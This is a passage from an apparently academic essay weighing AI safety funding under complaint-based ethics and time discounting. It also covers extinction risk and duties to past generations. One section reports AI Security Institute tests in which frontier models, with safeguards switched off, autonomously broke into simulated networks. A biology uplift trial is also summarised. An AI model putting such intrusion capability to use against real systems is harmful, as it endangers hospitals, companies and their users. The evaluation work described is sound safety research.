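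Comparing named patients with the average citizen might seem unfair, since the victims of a catastrophe would lose everything. Curran therefore also considers judging complaints by who will in fact be harmed. Suppose Bernard is dying of a disease, and exactly one of five healthy people will catch it, but nobody knows which. There is enough medicine to cure Bernard or vaccinate all five. If complaints depend on each person's prospects beforehand, Bernard's is far stronger than that of any of the five, who each face a 20% risk. But if they depend on who will in fact be harmed, one of the five has a complaint as strong as Bernard's, because without the vaccine one of them is certain to die.

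This second method still doesn't help the case for Arthur's research. If the citizens' risks were independent, like the risks of ordinary accidents, he could be confident that his donation would save about 50 of them. But an AI catastrophe would kill all of them or none, and there is a 99.99995% chance that the donation makes no difference to anyone. All 100 million complaints must therefore be discounted equally heavily, and under a strict view they can't be added together to make up for the discount.

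Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, reaches the same conclusion about a donor who must choose between cash for about a thousand very poor households and fundamental research on AI. Heikkinen adds that even if existing is a benefit, it is plausibly a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. Preventing extinction would then give a moderate benefit to a vast number of people, and complaint-based views do not allow such benefits to be added together.

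The table applies this to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate that $1 billion of AI safety work cuts everyone's risk of death by at least 0.001 percentage points. The other figures are invented.

| Person | Fall in risk of death | Strength of claim, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone alive, from $1 billion of AI safety work | 0.001 points | 1 |
| Healthy child who receives a bednet | 0.2 points | 200 |
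| Patient whom faulty hospital software wrongly refused treatment | 20 points | 20,000 |
| Child with severe malaria who receives treatment | 50 points | 50,000 |

If the software wrongly turned away 1,000 patients, correcting it would save an expected 200 lives, while the AI safety work would save an expected 80,000. On a view that adds up lives, the safety work is the better choice at equal cost. On a strict complaint-based view, correcting the software takes priority, even if only one patient were affected. The healthy child is an intermediate case. A single net removes only a small risk, but malaria deaths are largely independent of one another, so a charity that hands out a million nets can be almost certain of saving someone.

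Curran admits that the same reasoning would exclude much present-day work against natural disasters, which also offers each person a small reduction in a shared risk. This is a serious problem, since few people think a city wrongs its sick by building flood defences. Curran finds it plausible both that we must stop the train and that we may at least work on catastrophic risks, but suspects that no moral theory can consistently support both claims. Heikkinen advises longtermists to argue against complaint-based views rather than try to accommodate them.

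### A 1% risk for everyone

Someone worried about AI might object that the table makes the danger look too small, and the objection seems serious. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, each living person faces a risk that the average American would pay about $100,000 to avoid, based on the usual value of a statistical life.

A person's complaint about facing the whole risk is serious, but it is directed at whatever creates that risk. Their claim to a donation depends on how much the donation improves their prospects. If the risk is 1% and $1 billion removes a hundredth of it, the risk falls to 0.99%. Each person's claim is then ten times as strong as in the table, but still only a twentieth as strong as the healthy child's claim to a net.

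Choices that change people's risk by more give them much stronger claims. The safety budget in Jones's baseline would cut everyone's risk from 1% to 0.67%, which gives each person a stronger claim than the child has to a net. A company that decides not to launch a system with a 1% chance of killing everyone would remove that whole risk, but only if no rival would launch a similar system anyway. Everyone's complaint therefore supports a binding agreement among all developers much more clearly than restraint by one developer.

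A one-point claim is still far weaker than the claim of a patient facing certain death, so a strict view would help the patient first. On a moderate view, the eight billion claims could prevail if each were strong enough to add up against a death. Curran suggests that a smaller harm can count against a greater one only if a person may let someone else suffer the greater harm to avoid suffering the smaller one. For example, Harry must help a child he sees choking across a road, even though crossing carries a tiny risk that a car will kill him.

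Putting a dollar value on the risks shows roughly where the line falls. If avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, avoiding a 0.001% risk is worth $100. Most people would say Harry must give up $100 to save the child, but far fewer would say he must give up $100,000. The test therefore excludes the claims that a single billion-dollar donation creates, but probably admits claims against the whole 1% risk.

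The awkward result is that a large safety programme could pass the test even though each billion-dollar part of it fails. Heikkinen grants that moderate views face severe problems when people make repeated choices, and funding research is a series of such choices.

Strict views have a worse problem, which is that they can favour an option that kills far more people. Heikkinen describes a choice, adapted from the philosopher Johann Frick, between two vaccines for a million children who will all die without one. The first vaccine leaves every child with a 1% risk of death. The second protects everyone except 10,000 children with a known gene, whom it kills. About 10,000 children die either way, but choosing the vaccine that spreads the risk seems right, and complaint-based views explain why. If the first vaccine instead left every child with a 40% risk of death, a strict view would still choose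 it, because it would raise the chance of survival by 60 percentage points for each child with the gene and lower it by only 40 for each of the others. About 400,000 children would then die instead of 10,000.

Heikkinen agrees that identified people can't have absolute priority over any number of unidentified ones, and points to Frick's proposal that the strongest individual complaint is only part of what makes an act right. This is the most defensible form of the view because it gives extra weight to the claim of the patient whom the software refused, but lets a large enough cut in a shared risk outweigh it.

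Giving priority to people in immediate danger can also count against slowing AI. A patient who will otherwise die this year but would have a 5% chance of being cured if AI arrived on schedule has a complaint against delay that is five times as strong as anyone's complaint against a 1% risk.

### How serious misuse is now

Misuse usually happens in separate incidents with separate victims. If criminals attack hundreds of hospitals and companies a year, better safeguards will almost certainly spare somebody, even if nobody can say whom. Complaint-based views that focus on who will in fact be harmed therefore support safeguards against frequent attacks more strongly than work on a single all-or-nothing catastrophe. The strength of that support depends on what AI enables attackers to do.

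The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute then spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberate way in.

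Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the Zero Energy cyber test in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of about 15 hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The same work cost $429 and took almost 43 hours with GPT-6 Astra. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability.

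AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the tests do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network during the attacks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The tests do show how much now depends on the safeguards, since the underlying ability is cheap to use and reliable. But safeguards work only on the models that have them, and anyone can modify an open-weight model, whose files are free to download. In 2025 such models trailed the best ones on cyber tasks by six to ten months. AISI later measured a narrower gap, though it cautioned that this does not predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

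The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming and much less certain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models without their safety filters.

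Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). However, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

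So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. For the core tasks as a whole, the pooled estimate of AI's effect is a factor of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. If unaided novices had a 0.1% chance each year of causing a pandemic that kills 80 million people, that would be 80,000 expected deaths a year. Multiplying that chance by 1.32 would add about 26,000 expected deaths a year, and the full range runs from 25,000 fewer to 108,000 more.

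The trial may overstate the danger in one respect, because the researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But its models are more than a year older than the ones that broke into Zero Energy, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not turn most beginners into capable virologists, but we can infer little from it about what a trained biologist could do with the models of late 2026.

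Biological misuse remains the greater worry for someone who adds up the losses of living people, because a single successful attack could kill millions. Someone who compares individual complaints instead of adding them up has more reason to start with cyberattacks, which are more frequent and more certain to have victims.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of the focus on extinction make a practical objection that doesn't depend on any theory of complaints. They say warnings about the end of humanity draw attention away from people AI already harms. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a prominent example, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of a future AI doomsday and more serious discussion of "actual risks".

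Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in a single style so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

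Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms:

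| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of extinction headlines | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (five-point scale) | +0.18 in the first experiment | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (ten-point scale) | +0.36 in the second experiment | +0.07 |
| Impact (ten-point scale) | −0.42 in the second experiment | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where no effect in the table was significant after the same correction.

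This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines immediately make people care less about bias or job losses. It doesn't address the more important version of the objection, that money, researchers' careers and politicians' time devoted to long-term risks can't also go to present ones, even if people worry about both. The experiments also didn't test the effects of years of such coverage. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. Some measures address both kinds of risk, such as rules that make developers test their models and report serious incidents.

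### What complaint-based views would fund first

Safeguards against misuse rank first among the five groups of intervention under complaint-based views that depend on who will in fact be harmed. Views based on each person's prospects beforehand favour people already in serious danger, such as patients refused by a faulty system or people targeted by criminals.

Alignment research that makes today's systems reliable in hospitals, courts and benefit offices has a high priority, because their mistakes can ruin individual lives. Research against a future takeover ranks much lower as a use for a single donation, although a programme large enough to remove most of a 1% risk would have a strong claim on public funds. A worldwide agreement to slow development might likewise remove a serious risk from everyone, but dying patients could object to the delay. Preventing lock-in ranks below these because,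 although people under a cruel regime would have very grave complaints, most projects change the chance of such a regime only slightly.

Complaint-based views give cultural practices some protection that they lack under totalism. Suppose a school district could save each taxpayer $5 a year by replacing the teachers of a minority language with AI tutors in English. If we add up the savings, as totalism requires, enough taxpayers would outweigh the loss to a few hundred families. On a complaint-based view, the district should keep the teachers, because one family's loss of the language it speaks with its grandparents is worse than one taxpayer's loss of $5.

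## Giving less weight to later welfare

A view that discounts later welfare counts everyone who will ever live, including contingent people, but gives them less weight the later they live. Discounting therefore weakens some arguments for AI safety far more than others, depending on how soon a disaster would come and how long its effects would last.

### Three reasons for a discount rate

Economists who compare costs now with benefits later usually start from the Ramsey formula, named after Frank Ramsey, who worked out in 1928 how much a society should save:

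r = δ + η × g

Here r is the yearly rate at which an extra pound of consumption loses value the later it arrives. Pure time preference is δ, the growth rate of consumption is g, and η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people grow richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. In that case, if δ is 1% and g is 2% a year, r is 3%.

A higher η gives more weight to poorer people, whenever they live. *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2024) recounts a dispute about η between climate economists. William Nordhaus gave an example in which η was 3. Nicholas Stern and Chris Taylor replied that moving money from a rich person to someone with a fifth as much would then be worthwhile even if more than 99% of it were lost in the transfer. They asked whether Nordhaus wanted that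 much redistribution today.

Growing wealth is a reason to value later pounds less, but not later lives. If AI makes people ten times richer, an extra £100 will do each of them less good, but dying will be at least as great a loss as it is now.

The remaining reason to discount later welfare is that nobody may be left to benefit. Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change set δ at 0.1% a year, only to account for the chance of human extinction, whereas Nordhaus used 1.5%. Someone who cares equally about every century should still allow for the chance that nobody will be alive in some of them, so Stern's figure isn't strictly pure time preference.

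### What pure time preference does to the stakes

Suppose the population stays constant and everyone alive has exactly 40 years left. If later welfare is discounted at 1% a year, the endless future is worth about 100 years of humanity's present welfare, and the next 40 years account for 33 of those. If everyone died today, the loss would therefore be about three times as large when all future people count as when only people now alive do. It would be about 25 times as large at 0.1% a year and 1.4 times at 3%. If people's remaining years instead range evenly from zero to 80, the loss is 3.2 times as large at 1%, 26 times at 0.1% and 1.6 times at 3%.

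Totalism produces far larger numbers. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future lives assumes about 100 million births a year for a million years. Discounted at 1% a year, those lives together count for about as much as 10 billion lives today. On their minimum figures for risk and effectiveness, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 0.018 lives, counting both future people and those already alive. The same amount spent on bednets saves 0.025 lives. The two are equal at a discount rate of about 0.6%. On these figures, Greaves and MacAskill are right that even a modest discount rate defeats their argument.

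But the minimum figures assume only a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 1%, $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, and the catastrophe would come in ten years. Even at a 3% discount rate, $100 for AI safety is then worth about 0.08 lives, more than three times as much as the same money spent on nets. Discounting also reduces the advantage nets have from mostly saving young children. Without discounting, 70 more years of life are worth 2.2 times as much as 32.5 years, but at 3% they are worth only 1.4 times as much.

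A catastrophe ten years away keeps 99% of its weight at a discount rate of 0.1% a year, about 90% at 1% and 74% at 3%. Someone who discounts and expects the danger within a decade therefore has almost as much reason to prevent it as someone who doesn't discount and counts only people alive today.

Discounting affects lasting harms much more than brief ones. The table compares four disasters for a constant population, with each loss measured in years of humanity's present welfare. The regime permanently halves everyone's welfare.

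| Disaster | No discounting | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies in 10 years | unlimited | 990 | 91 | 25 |
| Half of humanity dies in 10 years, and numbers recover 40 years later | 20 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| A permanent regime begins in 10 years | unlimited | 495 | 45 | 13 |
| A permanent regime begins in 50 years | unlimited | 476 | 31 | 4 |

At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a regime that begins in ten years is about 25 times as bad as the attack that kills half of humanity. At 3%, it is only 1.4 times as bad, and if it begins in 50 years instead, the attack is worse. Discounting doesn't change the comparison between extinction and a permanent regime that begins at the same time, because both losses continue forever.

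Beard and Kaczmarek argue that pure time preference hardly weakens the duty to prevent extinction but greatly weakens the duty to make a distant future slightly better. They are right about the order of priorities, since extinction is the worst disaster at every rate in the table. But raising the rate from 0.1% to 3% shrinks the loss from extinction about fortyfold, which matters a great deal when prevention competes with helping people now.

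### Arguments for favouring people nearer in time

The political philosopher Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time cannot make their needs more or less pressing. Mogensen (2019) replies in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that we can care more about some people without thinking that others have a lower moral status. For example, he cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think everyone else should care most about her.

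Mogensen extends partiality towards relatives to whole generations, and calls this discounting for kinship. The next generation are our children, or nephews and nieces, and the one after that are our grandchildren. If we may favour close relatives over distant ones, we may also give each generation less weight than the one before.

Derek Parfit raised two objections to using kinship in this way. One is that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen answers that they do seem to matter, and Beard and Kaczmarek note that most people think a parent may refuse to turn a runaway trolley onto their own child, even to save five strangers.

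Parfit's other objection, which matters more for the astronomical-stakes argument, is that kinship supports only a discount rate that falls over time. If our concern for descendants halved with every 25-year generation, the discount rate would be 2.8% a year, and after a thousand years a descendant would count for less than a trillionth as much as someone alive today. Few people think even a complete stranger counts for so little. If our concern instead levelled off at a tenth of what we have for people alive today, 10¹⁴ future lives would still count for as much as 10¹³ lives today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that some models of partiality are plausible, citing Mogensen and Setiya's *The Ethics of Existence* (2014), but doubt that any would discount future lives enough to defeat their argument.

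Kinship also doesn't seem to apply to strangers' descendants. Mogensen answers that humanity sometimes decides as a group, and that the next generation as a whole are the children of the present one. That reasoning applies better to a worldwide treaty on AI than to a private donation, since a donor has no special tie to most of the people the money would help.

Beard and Kaczmarek base their own argument on the direction of cause and effect. They imagine a collapsed mine with two shafts, joined by a tunnel that miners can pass through only from A to B. Injured miners in A can get help only from others in A, while those in B can get it from either shaft. An able miner in A who can save just one person should therefore give more weight to someone in A. Likewise, only we can help our contemporaries, whereas later generations can help one another.

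This is a good reason to leave much of the work of relieving future poverty to richer future people. It doesn't apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to help later, or to a dictatorship that its subjects could never remove. Only people alive before such a disaster can prevent it. Beard and Kaczmarek leave for later work the related question of what we should do if we know that future people who could help will choose not to.

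The economist Kenneth Arrow made another well-known argument for discounting, based on how much one generation must give up. Suppose an investment yields a small benefit every year forever. Without discounting, the total benefit from each pound is infinite, so we should keep investing until we have very little left. Arrow considered that an unacceptable burden. Beard and Kaczmarek agree, and suggest that it is fair to ask people to pay for a future benefit only if the return exceeds the long-term interest rate.

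Shulman and Thornley's package of safeguards would probably pass this test, since its benefits exceed its costs even at a discount rate of 7% a year. But we could also answer Arrow by limiting the sacrifice that any generation has to make. This would protect us without treating later people's welfare as less important, just as a limit on charitable duties needn't imply that the recipients matter less.

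### Arguments against

Beard and Kaczmarek discuss a case from the philosopher Harry Lloyd in which Betty, who will spend the rest of her life in a bunker, can deactivate one of two missiles. One will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. At any discount rate above about 0.26% a year, Betty should save the smaller town. At 3%, the 6,000 people count for about as much as 760 people today.

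Lloyd thinks Betty has a stronger duty to her contemporaries because she and they can influence more of the same events. Beard and Kaczmarek doubt that merely being able to influence the same events creates a special duty. People who find it obvious that Betty should save the 6,000 will doubt it too.

Discounting has more extreme implications over longer periods. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today outweighs a billion deaths 750 years from now. Ramsey wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination". He may have been less sure in private, since he elsewhere described his picture of the world as drawn in perspective, with people in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits, and said he applied the same perspective to time.

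Parfit, who wrote a critique of the social discount rate with the economist Tyler Cowen in 1992, pointed out that many reasons for discounting are about something other than time. If later people will be richer, we can give less weight to benefits for rich people, whenever they live. A general discount would also give less weight to benefits for future people who are poor. If a benefit may never arrive, we can multiply it by the probability that it will. Beard and Kaczmarek think this dispute is partly about terminology, because wealth, kinship and uncertainty all tend to change with time, and they think the arguments are stronger when combined.

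For AI, these reasons may not all support giving later welfare less weight. Subjects of a permanent dictatorship might be worse off than we are, so concern for the worse off would be a reason to give their welfare more weight. Their kinship to us would still be distant, and the chance that they will exist would depend on other risks. A single yearly discount rate does not show these differences.

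Some philosophers would even reverse the discount. *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations* (2024) argues that future people will probably be more morally deserving than we are, which gives us some reason to put their welfare ahead of our own. This argument depends on a guess that people will become morally better, which a permanent dictatorship could prevent.

The case for discounting later welfare at a constant rate of 1% or more is weak, because neither kinship nor fairness between generations supports discounting at the same rate forever. The case for giving some extra weight to our own and the next few generations is much better, but the total value of future welfare would still be enormous, though smaller.

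### What economists and governments use

Most moral philosophers favour a zero rate of pure time preference, while economists are more divided. Greaves and MacAskill cite a 2018 survey by Moritz Drupp and colleagues in which 38% of the responding economists, all specialists in discounting, agreed with a zero rate.

Ordinary people behave much less patiently. *The Paradox of Doom*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, compared with roughly 5% in models of the whole economy. At 33% a year, a loss ten years away keeps only 6% of its weight. The estimates vary widely, and the way people choose doesn't show that they are right to discount this much when other people's lives are at stake.

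American agencies follow Circular A-4, the guidance on cost-benefit analysis from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The 2003 version set discount rates of 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption. OMB proposed a single rate of 1.7% in a draft revision and settled on 2% in the final 2023 version, according to Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump's Executive Order 14192 then revoked the revision and restored the 2003 rates, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The discount rates that OMB (2026) issued in March do not apply to regulations.

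| Official rate | Weight after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (2023 revision) | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 3% (2003, restored) | 74% | 23% | 5% |
| 7% (2003, restored) | 51% | 3% | 0.1% |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% makes a benefit 50 years away count for 11 times as much, but one ten years away for only 1.6 times as much. Shulman and Thornley's cautious estimate of benefits rises from $646 billion at 7% to about $1.04 trillion at 2%. Both figures exceed the cost of less than $400 billion, so the change in official policy does not affect whether the package is worthwhile. The change matters much more for protections against a regime that would do most of its harm later this century.

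These rates reflect growing wealth and the return on investments as well as pure time preference. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, examines four reasons economists give for basing discount rates on market interest rates. He thinks philosophers have refuted three but misunderstood the fourth. Even if market rates are the right way to compare sums of money, it doesn't follow that a death in 2100 matters less than one today.

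### Extinction risk as a discount rate

People can reject pure time preference and still give little weight to the distant future. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, report that Cowen does so because he thinks the annual risk of extinction is high enough that we should mainly consider the next few thousand years. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect to last about another 1,000 years. With 100 million births a year, the expected number of future lives is 100 billion, the same total that a pure time preference of 0.1% would give.

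Growiec and Prettner model how this risk affects patience. Each year, humanity goes extinct with probability M and, if it survives, any given person dies with probability m. A selfish person multiplies the value of each successive year by (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event would prevent them from experiencing it. With a 1% extinction risk and a 2.5% chance of dying, they discount by about 3.5% a year.

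Someone who cares about their family as much as themselves has less reason to favor earlier welfare, because children replace the people who die. If births exactly offset deaths, the discount factor is just 1 − M, so a 1% extinction risk produces a 1% discount rate. The same holds in the long run for a government that adds up everyone's welfare. If the goal is to pass on genes, individual deaths still affect the discount rate somewhat, because each child carries only half of a parent's genes and so only partly replaces that parent.

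If M rises from 1% to 2%, the selfish person's rate rises from 3.5% to about 4.5%, while the rate for someone who cares equally about descendants doubles. For the second person, a project whose benefits arrive in 30 years then keeps 55% of its value instead of 74%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that learning of a greater danger makes people less willing to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction, which makes extinction even more likely. This effect depends on uncertainty about when extinction will happen. If everyone knew the exact date, the years before it would keep the same relative weights.

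The paradox is plausible for slow investments such as schools and power stations, but much less so for safety work on an AI system that might kill everyone in five years. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe that a measure will itself lower the extinction risk, which is the whole purpose of AI safety work. Their argument therefore applies mainly to people who think the danger is real but doubt that anyone can reduce it. It is also theoretical, without evidence that people who hear about AI risk become less patient.

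Using the whole extinction risk as a discount rate is a related mistake. We should discount only for background risks that our choice doesn't affect, and count the risk we are trying to reduce as part of what is at stake. For example, a town deciding whether to build a flood wall shouldn't reduce its estimate of the wall's value because the town might flood without it. Beard and Kaczmarek make the same distinction for extinction.

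The model also implies that reducing one extinction risk makes work on others more valuable. If better alignment research permanently cuts the total extinction risk from 1% to 0.5% a year, humanity's expected future doubles from 100 years to 200. Preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction is then worth about twice as much.

Uncertainty about the background risk also makes the distant future matter more than a single average rate suggests. Suppose the annual risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%. Humanity then has about a 45% chance of surviving another thousand years, almost entirely because the lower figure might be right. The average rate of about 0.5% would give a chance of less than 1%. Someone who discounts only for extinction can therefore conclude that the stakes are astronomical if there is a modest chance that humanity will become very safe.

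### Whether the danger will pass

A high extinction risk makes prevention more urgent, but if the risk stays high, prevention also achieves less. If humanity faces a 20% risk at the end of every century, removing this century's risk raises the expected number of later centuries from four to five. The gain would also be one century if the recurring risk were 1% or 50%, because removing a higher risk increases the chance of survival more, but the expected future after it is proportionally shorter.

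Longtermists who think the current risk is high therefore need the time of perils hypothesis, which Schmidt and Barrett describe as the claim that the annual risk will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next century or so. The table shows how much depends on this hypothesis, with no discounting for time.

| Extinction risk after this century | Centuries gained by removing this century's 20% risk |
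|---|---|
| Stays at 20% per century | 1 |
| Falls to 1% per century | 20 |
| Falls to 0.1% per century | 200 |
| Stays at 20% for four more centuries, then falls to 0.1% | 83 |

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave an economic reason to expect such a fall in a 2020 paper that he later developed with Philip Trammell. As Bostrom summarises the argument, humanity is now advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it, but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives while survival remains just as valuable, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth could therefore shorten the dangerous period and improve humanity's long-run chances, even if it makes the near future more dangerous.

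This works against Growiec and Prettner's effect, in which people become less willing to invest when they perceive a greater danger. Both effects could occur at once. The costly American response to Covid, which Jones cites, favours Aschenbrenner's view when a danger is immediate, but it is weak evidence that people would pay for protection against a danger most have never seen.

Thorstad objects that the longtermist argument needs the risk to fall to a very low level soon and stay there. A fall from 20% to 10% per century would raise the gain in the table only from one century to two. Aschenbrenner's mechanism explains why richer people would want more safety, but it can't guarantee that spending more on safety will work. That is especially doubtful for AI, because each company gains from moving faster while everyone shares the danger. A richer society might also build new dangerous technologies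 faster than it learns to control them.

Superintelligence might end the time of perils. Bostrom suggests that an aligned system could help countries avoid war and counter new biological weapons, and that without one, existential risk seems likely to increase as other technologies advance. This is a more direct reason to expect a large fall in risk than economic growth alone. But keeping the risk near zero for thousands of centuries might require permanent control over dangerous technologies, and whoever held that control could also lock in their own rule. The time-of-perils hypothesis is too plausible for a totalist to ignore, but nobody has shown that it is likely, and the 200-century figure depends on it.

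The dispute hardly matters to someone with a pure time preference of 1% a year. For them, removing this century's risk is worth about seven years of present welfare in every row of the table, because almost all the difference between the rows lies too far in the future to count for much.

### What a discounter would fund first

Alignment research remains a top priority for someone who discounts at 1 to 3% a year and expects dangerous systems within a decade. It protects people alive today and the next few generations, who together account for nearly all the welfare that still has much weight. Work that produces results soon is more valuable than slow foundational research, unless the slower work is much more likely to succeed.

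Safeguards against misuse rank close behind, and may rank first for someone who thinks a large attack is more likely than extinction. At a 3% annual discount rate, an attack ten years from now that kills half of humanity is about a third as bad as extinction at the same date, even if the population recovers 40 years later.

Preventing lock-in ranks third, but its priority depends heavily on the discount rate. At 0.1%, it ranks alongside alignment research, as it does for a totalist. At 3%, the most valuable work is on preventing coups that could happen in the next few years, and safeguards against a regime that might emerge in 50 years deserve little funding today.

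Slowing development comes next, since pure time preference usually favours a somewhat later launch of superintelligence.

A discounter who counts only welfare still ranks cultural practices last. Keeping a minority language in schools has a somewhat stronger claim than a project whose benefits are several centuries away, because its benefits begin with today's children. Discounting for kinship gives these children's parents another reason to care, since their own grandchildren will be the next to speak the language or lose it.

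## Duties to past generations and the value of what already exists

If everyone alive freely chose to have no more children, humanity would end in about a century without anyone dying early. A totalist would count the missing future welfare as an enormous loss, but on many other views it is hard to find anything wrong. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argues that contractualists, who compare individual complaints, can accept only the last two. Neither would apply to a childless extinction that everyone welcomed.

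Many people who think future happiness gives us no reason to create anyone still believe that the end of humanity would be a loss. Philosophers have defended this belief by appealing to what earlier generations gave up, to projects still under way, and to the value of things that already exist.

### The partnership of the dead, the living and the unborn

Edmund Burke described society as a partnership across generations in his 1790 attack on the French Revolution. He thought the partnership had to include the dead and the unborn because a society's aims take many generations to achieve, so the living control it only temporarily. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conservatism*, he also believed that old institutions contain a practical wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. He therefore preferred gradual reform to rebuilding society from abstract principles.

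Thomas Paine objected that neither the dead nor the unborn exist, so they can't owe each other anything. In *A Partnership for the Ages*, the philosopher Richard Dees replies that we already treat the dead as having interests. If a woman asks for a grave beside her husband of 55 years and her family buries her elsewhere, most people would say the family wronged her. David Hume asked Adam Smith to publish one of Hume's books after Hume died, and Smith let him down by not doing it.

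Dees compares society to a marriage, which a couple usually want to last for its own sake, rather than to a medical practice, which its partners will dissolve once it stops being profitable. The partners in a society never agreed to join, so Dees bases their duties on reciprocity. No generation may ask of another what it would refuse to do itself, and each should leave the world at least as good as it found it, if it can. The generation that fought the Second World War made enormous sacrifices to do so, and later generations should be willing to make similar ones if similar threats arise. A serious risk of an AI catastrophe would seem to be such a threat.

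Our duties to the dead are weaker. Dees thinks we must respect their traditions but need not follow them. We should give a sound tradition some weight and abandon it only deliberately, after considering what we would lose. A stronger duty would let the dead control how we live.

Dees writes about national societies and leaves open whether humanity as a whole forms a partnership. That question matters little for extinction, which would end every national partnership. It matters more for a smaller loss, such as the disappearance of one nation's customs, because people elsewhere may have no duty to preserve those customs.

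### Sacrifices that extinction would waste

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard make the stronger claim that ending humanity, even if everyone alive agreed to it, would wrong the people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity.

Kaczmarek and Beard's main example is a liver transplant. Jeff will die without a new liver, and Michael, a stranger, gives him part of his own, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people would say Jeff has wronged Michael. Kaczmarek and Beard generalise from this to anyone who goes beyond their duty and makes a great sacrifice, reasonably believing that it will enable someone else to achieve a greater good. If the beneficiary then fails to promote that good, they wrong the person who made the sacrifice.

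Finneron-Burns replied in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. If a soldier died in 1944 to free Europe, decades of freedom may already have made the sacrifice worthwhile, even if humanity ends tomorrow. She also doubts that we betray anyone's trust, since trust requires an agreement and we never made one with the dead. If you give your neighbours a million dollars hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, she thinks they have not betrayed you.

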